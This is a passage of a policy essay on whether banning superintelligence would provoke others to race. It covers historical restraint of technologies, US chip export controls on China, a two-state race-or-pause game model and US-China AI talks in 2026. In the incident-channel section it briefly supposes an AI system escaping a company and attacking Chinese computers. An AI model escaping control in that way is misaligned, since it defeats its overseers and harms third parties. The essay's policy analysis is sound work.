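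In July 2026 the US government adopted a stricter policy that ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that potentially dangerous work can still receive federal money after an enhanced review, and that institutions will have to monitor some research the government doesn't fund. It is too soon to know how laboratories will respond.

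### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, although the US never passed a national ban. A few people set out to clone a human anyway. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned girl but produced no evidence. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 by a similar method.

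The bans may have succeeded partly because many of them were narrow. California prohibited reproductive cloning in 2002, the same year it protected the right to clone embryos for their cells. Scientists there could accept the prohibition because it didn't affect the research they cared about. The Senate bill that mobilised the diabetes campaigners didn't distinguish between the two kinds of cloning.

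Restraint on heritable gene editing, which makes genetic changes that a child can pass on, has been less complete. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. The Statement on Superintelligence sets similar conditions. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and investigators found that he had forged ethical approval. A third edited child was born the following year.

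Nothing suggests that the restrictions motivated He Jiankui. New editing tools had made the procedure much easier, and he wanted to be first. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and no births followed. Berg, who had doubted that his model would suit such disputes, joined other scientists in calling for a moratorium in 2019. Nobody has announced another attempt, but a secret one would be hard to detect. Commercial interest has grown. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up with $30 million, had looked for countries that would allow embryo editing.

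### Technologies that people chose not to build

Yudkowsky and Soares think such restraint is ordinary. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a supplement to their book, they point out that the US strictly regulates medicines, housing and nuclear power, and even requires hairdressers to pass an exam. They think governments restrain many useful technologies too much, and that it would be absurd not to restrain one that could kill everyone.

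Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded the group AI Impacts, has collected examples to challenge the idea that valuable technologies are inevitable. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists cases in which people had strong incentives to proceed but held back out of concern for others. It has investigated three:

- Geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited even the experiments.
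- Some countries have given up nuclear power, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic, and $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. A list of restrained technologies also leaves out those that people tried and failed to restrain, which is the opposite bias to that of a list of famous failures. It can refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, but it can't be used to estimate how often people do so.

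A common objection is that people gave up these technologies because they offered little profit or military advantage. How soon the profit arrives also matters. A comment under *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nuclear power was easier to restrain than AI will be because a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

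The objection applies well to human cloning, which has few potential customers and no obvious military use. Gain-of-function research brings scientists grants and prestige but rarely leads to a product. Geoengineering could be very valuable, but its benefits would spread worldwide, so no company could easily charge for them.

This explanation works less well for recombinant DNA. At the time of Asilomar, scientists expected the technique to lead quickly to new drugs, and it later created an industry. They still paused some experiments, but only for months. Nuclear power was valuable too, but a country that closed its reactors could get electricity from other sources. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited. People seem more willing to give up something profitable when the halt is short or they can get most of the benefit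 another way.

These cases barely test the military half of the objection. Recombinant DNA had an obvious military use, which the Soviet Union pursued in secret. But most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have gone without nuclear weapons, even though such weapons have clear military value.

### Provocation, displacement and restraint

Among these cases, only California's vote was clearly provoked by a restriction, and that restriction left other funders free to pay for the same work. If Congress had made the research a crime, a state ballot could not have made it legal. The stem cell limit also pushed research to states and countries that welcomed it. The countries that prohibited the work produced much less of it, which looks like lasting restraint at home, even though scientists elsewhere continued.

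Human cloning is the best example of lasting worldwide restraint. Heritable gene editing has mostly been restrained too, but for a much shorter time. There has been one proven case of concealment, and investors are now interested. The halt on recombinant DNA research was meant to be temporary, and regulation replaced it.

Like the federal limits on stem cell research, the gain-of-function pause withdrew only federal money, but no state's voters offered billions of dollars to replace it. Millions of patients and their families hoped stem cell research would lead to cures, while few people outside virology wanted experiments that made flu viruses more contagious. A funding limit may therefore provoke a large response only when many people badly want the results and can still pay for the work legally.

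## What chip export controls did to China's chip effort

Since 2019 the US has denied China more and more of the technology needed to make advanced chips and run AI. China has responded by trying to make its own, so the controls are a large modern test of forced self-reliance. A company that loses access to the world's best chips can't easily find another supplier, whereas researchers who lost federal money after the 2001 stem cell limit could look for another donor.

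### What the US has denied China

Developers need a growing number of specialised chips to train advanced AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that OpenAI used about 25,000 to train GPT-4, and cites experts who think a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. Developers also need data and good algorithms, but governments can restrict chips more easily because the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them.

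The US began by restricting sales to individual Chinese companies. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* records that it put Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, on its Entity List in May 2019, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in December 2020. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to companies on the list. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to the whole country, restricting China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

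The US then loosened its controls. In November 2025 it suspended for one year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies that listed firms own, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, and in January BIS began to consider licences case by case. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that this could allow exports of up to a million chips. But China has in effect blocked H200 imports to make its companies use domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

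In November 2026 the US tightened the controls again. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to rent chips they couldn't buy. The new rule requires a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need licences, and that the rule tightens the limits on foreign factories. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the US, so Chinese companies could move their rentals there.

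### The case that denial provoked China

The simplest evidence is the growth of China's national chip funds. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* gives these sizes:

| Year | Size of fund | American controls by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $22 billion | None of those above |
| 2019 | $29 billion | Huawei on the Entity List |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | Country-wide controls of 2022 and 2023 |
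| Late 2025 (reported plan) | Up to $70 billion | Further tightening in December 2024 |

The first fund shows that China wanted its own chip industry years before the US cut anyone off. The second was about a third larger, but its managers had already planned most of that increase. Bloomberg reported in March 2018, more than a year before the US listed Huawei, that the managers hoped to raise 150 to 200 billion yuan. They eventually raised about 204 billion.

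The third fund fits the provocation claim better. It was 64% larger than the second and came 19 months after the country-wide controls. Those controls may have surprised Beijing, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls, and governments everywhere became more interested in AI chips, so China would probably have spent more anyway. The latest figure is even weaker evidence, because Bloomberg reported it as the top of a range that started at $28 billion, for a package officials were only considering.

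Chinese companies have also taken a larger share of their home market. The research firm TrendForce, cited by The Korea Times, expects them to supply nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21% from 34% in 2025. *Higher walls, stronger innovation*, in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, cites unnamed "reports" that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from about 10% in 2021 to 41% in 2026. It also cites a Morgan Stanley projection of 86% by 2030. The two figures for 2026 may be far apart because TrendForce's covers servers sold in China, while the People's Daily figure covers all the AI chips China needs.

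The domestic share of chip purchases can rise without any increase in domestic production. Suppose Chinese customers buy 66 domestic chips and 34 foreign ones in one year. If they can get only 17 foreign chips the next year and still buy 66 domestic ones, the domestic share rises from 66% to nearly 80%, even though they buy 17 fewer chips in total.

Huawei's sales are better evidence of growth. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) reports a forecast that Huawei's chip revenue will rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The forecast is third-hand, because the piece summarizes a Fox News article, and some of the increase comes from customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

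Huawei's leaders credit the US for the company's chip work. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said in an interview that Huawei would not have done this work if the US hadn't forced it to, and thanked the US for enabling China's chip industry "to truly grow" (TechRadar, *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*). Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked the New York Times in November to pass on his thanks to President Trump (Stan 2026, *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*). Their account is plausible for Huawei itself, which relied on foreign factories until it lost access to them. But Huawei gains if Americans decide the controls are useless, and Xu also conceded that its chipmaking is some years behind.

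### Who makes the argument

Many of those who say the controls backfired would profit from their removal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Daniel Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, says the controls convinced Chinese companies and officials that self-sufficiency had become necessary. His think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, has corporate supporters. Dario Amodei, who wants the US to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, also has an interest, because he runs a company that competes with Chinese developers.

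Castro and Huang reasonably argue that a company that buys Nvidia's chips also builds its software around them, which makes it hard to switch. Once US export controls force it to switch, it may never come back, even if the US relaxes them. China's reluctance to accept H200s could be an example, although China's government had wanted self-sufficiency since 2014 and might have restricted imports anyway once Chinese chips were good enough.

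In September 2026, news stories reported that the controls had helped China remove bottlenecks in its supply chain. One of them, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026), relies on a Morgan Stanley count of 229 companies that listed on the stock market in Shanghai, which the South China Morning Post had reported. The count suggests that investors have backed many Chinese technology companies. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show how many companies would have raised money without the controls.

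### Studies with a comparison group

The best evidence of provocation concerns an earlier American control. In 2007 the US began requiring licences for exports to China of certain products, including some electronics, if they were for military use. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories but removed 18 of them before the rule took effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had been importing the 59 restricted products with firms that had imported only the other 18. Relative to that second group, they found that:

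- Imports of the restricted products from the US fell by 89.5%, and imports from the whole world by 55.4%.
- Spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1%, and patent applications rose by 41.3%.
- Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed more than four times as many patents related to them.

This is measured evidence of forced self-reliance, and the effect grew over several years. However, a patent is not a working product, and Liu and colleagues don't show that the firms ended up with anything as good as what they had lost. Officials also removed the 18 products for reasons such as their military usefulness, so the two groups of firms may have differed from the start. Because both groups were Chinese, the comparison also leaves out the effect of any national programme that helped them equally.

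Studies of the Entity List disagree. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones. It found that companies produced fewer patents after being listed, and that other inventors cited those patents less. The decline occurred entirely among companies that had previously worked with American inventors. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, by Hayakawa and Yang (2025), found no increase in listed companies' R&D spending or R&D intensity (usually spending as a share of revenue). *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, a 2024 study of listed manufacturers, found that R&D intensity rose by 16.58% the next year.

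A rise in research intensity can be misleading, because intensity also rises when revenue falls. A company that spent the same on research while its revenue dropped by 14% would show an increase of about that size. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that being listed cut companies' revenue by 58% and their staff by 33%. The companies stayed solvent, but the sample favours survivors because it includes only companies that kept reporting their finances. Albertson and colleagues work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They also cite several papers that found more innovation at listed companies, so the disagreement isn't settled.

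The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and Liu and colleagues found a very large increase among domestic suppliers of restricted goods. This makes sense, because losing an American supplier hurts a company but gives a new customer to any Chinese company that can replace that supplier. The controls therefore probably provoked work on materials, tools and components, even if the companies they targeted shrank.

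None of this evidence measures the effects of the country-wide controls of 2022 very well, because they left no unrestricted Chinese companies for comparison. The nearest substitute is to compare restricted fields of technology with unrestricted ones. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, relative to others, and that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad. It measures how knowledge moves between countries, not how well China makes chips.

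### Whether China has more computing power

China can try harder to make chips and still end up with fewer than it would have bought without the controls. Its factories are well behind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, the chipmaker SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation because it can't buy the equipment for newer ones. China is also weak in memory. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a fast memory for AI chips that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable.

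Using assumptions that favour Huawei, the Council also estimates that the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, those chips would provide only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Stan reports that the research group Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4% in 2026. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

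These comparisons show how far Huawei is behind Nvidia, but Huawei would probably be behind without the controls too. The net-effect test is whether China has more computing power than it would have had if the US had kept selling it chips. IFP estimates that a million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China can make in 2026. So even if China would have made no AI chips without the controls, its production that year would make up for only about a quarter of the computing power it could have had by buying those H200s.

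That calculation assumes China would let its companies buy the chips, which it has mostly refused to do. It also covers only one year, and China's own factories can keep growing. The Institute for Progress separately estimates that, for chips made in 2026, the US would have a lead of 21 to 49 times if it exports no chips and nobody smuggles them. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on how developers use the newest chips, but they don't overlap.

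The controls have never worked as completely as the first of those estimates assumes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Estimates of compute rented abroad in November 2026 range from a fifth to two-fifths of China's supply. Smuggling, a form of concealment, and renting abroad, a form of displacement, have both eased the shortage. They also suggest that domestic chips have not replaced American ones, since companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble if Huawei could supply them.

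### Loose and strict enforcement

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, models the next four years and compares the computing power installed in the US with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In its loose scenario, President Trump strikes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium says that either policy makes sense only if the government first stops smuggling and unregulated rentals.

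In 2027 the US would have about 7 times as much compute as China under the loose policy and 12 times as much under the strict one. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how quickly China expands its own production, which Rhodium treats as an open question:

| American compute as a multiple of China's, 2030 | China's production grows slowly | China's production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose policy | 5 | 3 |
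| Strict policy | 17 | 5 |

These numbers allow a rough test of the provocation claim. If China's production grows at the same speed under both policies, strict enforcement always leaves it further behind. If strict enforcement provoked China enough to turn slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the loose policy with slow growth. Provocation would then have cancelled the benefit of strict enforcement but not reversed it. Strict enforcement would leave China with more compute than the loose policy would only if it pushed Chinese production beyond Rhodium's optimistic case.

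The test stops at 2030, and the argument for backfire is strongest after that. If the controls have made China build an industry it would otherwise have neglected, the benefit to China could keep growing for decades. But China's progress also depends on machines it still buys abroad to print circuits onto silicon. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China imported about 90 of these immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025. With enough of them, it could approach American levels of AI chipmaking within a decade. If it does, gaps in the controls may have contributed as much as the effort the controls provoked.

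Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is that the US commits to neither policy while China keeps pursuing self-reliance. That could be the worst combination for the US, because Chinese companies would still have a reason to replace American suppliers and would still get many of the chips. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule, which officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

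### Chips and models

China is close to the US in AI models despite being far behind in chips and compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the US and its allies dominant in semiconductors but put China level with them in AI models. Hindustan Times describes Chinese models as about six months behind.

Defence24 takes this as evidence of provocation, arguing that a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Its example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which performed remarkably well though it was trained on less advanced Nvidia chips. Scarcity probably did encourage efficiency. But efficient methods also help developers who have plenty of chips, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. DeepSeek might also have built something better with more chips.

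Chinese developers also rely a good deal on American hardware. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which suggests that six leading Chinese models were trained on Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell type. Chinese companies can get these only by renting or smuggling them. Some Chinese developers have also trained their models on answers from American models. The small gap between Chinese and American models may therefore reflect how badly the controls leaked, and it is weak evidence of whether Chinese chips can replace American ones.

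The November rule should make this clearer. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that the company's model training will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive has warned that its compute shortage could worsen over the next two years. Companies seldom volunteer bad news to investors, so these statements are fairly credible. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are in more danger because they have no other business to fund them through a delay. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that will suggest that the lack of chips held developers back more than it spurred them to innovate.

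### How the controls differ from a ban

The US denies China chips while using ever more of them itself, so China would fall behind the US if it gave up its chip effort. A ban on superintelligence that covered both countries would not put either in that position. The controls also withhold chips from Chinese hospitals, shops and universities, as well as from companies trying to build the most powerful AI. This gives many Chinese customers a reason to want domestic chips, including people with no interest in superintelligence.

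The controls also have a different purpose, which is to keep the US ahead, and they can do that even if both countries move faster. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that they can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining them with sustained investment in American innovation. That is sensible advice for preserving a lead, but it could make superintelligence harder to prevent, because a country 12 times ahead in compute may build it first.

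## Would a ban on superintelligence make others pursue it harder?

Opponents of an American ban usually predict that China would keep pursuing superintelligence without the US. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint from China's state-run Global Times. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that even Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, who wants to slow down, says the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal is that China might not slow down too. The American Enterprise Institute points to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

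Wu's plan shows that a large Chinese company intends to build superintelligence, but not that it would try harder if the Americans stopped. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Graylin rejects even the weaker prediction that China won't slow down if America does, calling it "complete BS". Past behaviour can't settle the question, because neither government has tried stopping.

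### A model of two states

Roussel and colleagues treat the question as a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. Four quantities determine which choice serves a state better:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and similar resources.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
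- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a loss of control would be on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whichever of them built the system, and it can be much greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, neither a lead nor a sprint does much to decide who wins.

In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses can still win, and it then avoids that risk because pausing means halting temporarily to make the technology safe. The model therefore fits a conditional prohibition better than a permanent ban.

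The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disasters such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. They note that median forecasts of extinction alone are nearer 5%. Those answers are compatible with 15%, but also with figures well above or below it. The assumption that pausing removes all the risk favours a moratorium, since the safety work might fail.

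The game has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each would prefer that both paused, but will race if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

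They conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if losing control would be harmful enough, though they accept that there seems to be limited room for one now. Two of the seven authors, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, and others at the institute commented on drafts. This connection matters mainly for the choice of assumptions, since anyone can check the algebra.

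In the model, leaders act on how much harm they expect from losing control of AI. A government that underrates the danger will race even if pausing would serve it better. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite scientists' open letters, opinion polls and a 2023 declaration in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But much of this evidence concerns people who couldn't order a ban. President Trump, who could at least propose one, said in September 2026 that calls to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). NDTV reports that he also said "whoever wins AI wins". In the model's terms, he was describing a large advantage for the winner and little harm from losing control.

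### A worked example

A simplified version of the model, with illustrative numbers, shows why trust matters so much. Two equally capable states each choose whether to race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. As in the full model, a racer's win has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe.

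A state that races against a pausing rival therefore wins safely 76.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.85) and causes a catastrophe 13.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.15). The same arithmetic gives a state's average result for every combination:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| State races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Pausing is better once C is more than about 2 if the rival also pauses, but only once C is more than about 22 if the rival races. The threshold is so much higher when the rival races because pausing alone cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 10% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%.

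Between 2 and 22, each state should pause only if it is confident enough that the other will. The confidence it needs depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be:

| Perceived cost of catastrophe (C) | Confidence in the rival's pause needed to justify pausing |
|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 22 or more | None needed |

A ban that the states don't trust can lead both to race. Suppose both put C at 5 and are holding back, each 60% confident that the other is doing the same. They then sign a ban without inspections, and research that used to be public becomes secret. If their confidence falls to 30%, both should race, although both would still prefer that neither did. A one-sided ban can also lead to racing. If one state demands that the other stop while it carries on itself, the second state knows its rival is racing and should race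 too, unless it puts C above 22.

A one-sided pause has the opposite effect if the rival believes in it. At any value of C, a state has more reason to pause if it knows its rival has paused, because it no longer needs to race to avoid losing to a racer. A state that puts C at 5 would race against a racing rival but stop if convinced the rival had stopped. So the example supports the provocation claim only where a ban is unequal or leaves each side doubting the other. Because states in the example can only race or pause, it also can't represent a government that is already racing and doubles its budget because of a ban.

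The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. If a racer's win had only a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the thresholds would rise from 2 and 22 to about 8 and 75. If racing raised a state's chance of winning to only 68%, as it does in one of Roussel and colleagues' settings, they would fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

They also change if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time when both made the same choice, and racing against a pausing rival still multiplied a state's odds of winning by nine. If its rival paused, the leader should pause too once C exceeded about 0.2, but the state behind should do so only once C exceeded about 3.7. Amodei's plan is to keep China short of chips while seeking its cooperation, but a larger American lead would make it easier for the US to pause and harder to persuade China to do the same.

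### How Chinese commentators read the calls to slow down

Many Chinese commentators saw the American proposals as an attempt to hold China back. A Global Times editorial, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), objected above all to the order of the steps in Amodei's September essay. In its reading, he wanted first to cut off China's supplies and widen the American lead, and only then to negotiate a joint slowdown. The editorial lists his measures against China: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and protection against the theft of model weights.

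Technology commentator Xiang Ligang, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, thought Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing AI globally needs China's cooperation while wanting to extend the American lead. Telecoms expert Ma Jihua, quoted by Sputnik, doubted that the companies were sincere: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A foreign ministry spokesman called such talk fearmongering. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by The Korea Times, described the Chinese government's difficulty more neutrally, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also restricted China's access to compute.

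China's newspapers described this proposal fairly accurately, though they have a reason to portray any American safety proposal as containment, because their government wants the chip controls relaxed. Amodei wanted to keep the controls and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US. The commentators were objecting to unequal terms, so their reaction is poor evidence of how China would respond to a ban that stopped American companies too.

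Some signs suggest that China might respond differently. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a commentary in the official China Daily that mocked the American companies for planning "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China", but also said that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. Chinese standards officials have also warned that AI may go beyond human control. Other Chinese officials worry more about who controls AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September about the danger of AI in the hands of "hostile forces", a fear that would give a government reason to want powerful systems of its own.

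Poorer countries share some of the suspicion. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. A ban drafted by the US and its allies alone would face criticism from this group.

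ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes the thinking of one Chinese developer, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his speciality, writing highly efficient code for chips, within six months to a year. He feels he must still join "the cruel arms race" because other companies would keep building their models if he stopped. He also says he stays at DeepSeek partly because he doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Chinese technologists who commented on his post overwhelmingly agreed with him.

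Fear of an American monopoly clearly motivates Liu, and a ban that preserved Anthropic's lead would probably make that fear worse. But he describes a response to American companies racing ahead, and a ban that stopped them would remove the reason for it. American calls for a slowdown caused a good deal of anger, but there is no evidence that they led anyone in China to put more money or chips into AI, so they have not so far met the definition of provocation.

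### What the US and China agreed in 2026

Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments began to talk. In May, South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold a formal dialogue on AI. Roytburg reports that the first dialogue took place in September, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The US proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

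The presidents met again in Washington that week. They agreed to hold another round of the dialogue by November and to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both points, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Berkowitz points out that the governments did not say which incidents would count or what notice they would have to give each other. Trump wrote publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. But hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

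In November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, they pledged to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi proposed working together to prevent security risks, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how their understanding on military AI will work.

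The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". This was a new position for Trump, who had said for months that regulation would help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

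None of these announcements limits how capable an AI system may become or how much compute anyone may use to train one. Neither country has agreed to stop anything or to admit inspectors. The rivalry over chips continued throughout. The US had tightened its controls days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

The incident channel could still help if, for example, an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers. A prompt warning might stop China's government from treating the attack as deliberate. But a channel through which governments report their own accidents can't show that a rival has paused. According to Roytburg, Amodei had proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each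 other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. The US and China have instead started with alerts, which require less trust than the other steps but also do less to build it.

### Secret and reckless builders

Another objection is that a ban could fail because careful developers would obey it, leaving the work to secret programmes and people who care little about safety. This objection combines a claim about what those builders could do with a claim about whether the ban would make them try harder.

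Developing superintelligence is currently too large a project for a reckless millionaire or a small criminal group, and a state would find it hard to hide the data centres. Miotti points out in Persuasion that advanced AI chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and a single Dutch company, ASML, which builds the machines needed to make them. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite pictures to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

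Hiding what happens inside the buildings is easier. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The Soviet Union used its civilian biotechnology industry as cover for its weapons programme, and ordinary AI services would hide a secret training programme even better, because they use the same chips. Chips can also disappear on the way to their destination, and smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of them into China. Inspectors would therefore need to count the chips and enter data centres to check how people use them.

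A secret builder could start from existing models. Chinese companies have published models close to the American frontier that anyone can download, according to a JPMorgan analysis that Sputnik quotes. No ban could recall every copy. A ban adopted in 2027 would therefore leave secret builders with a better starting point than one adopted in 2024 would have.

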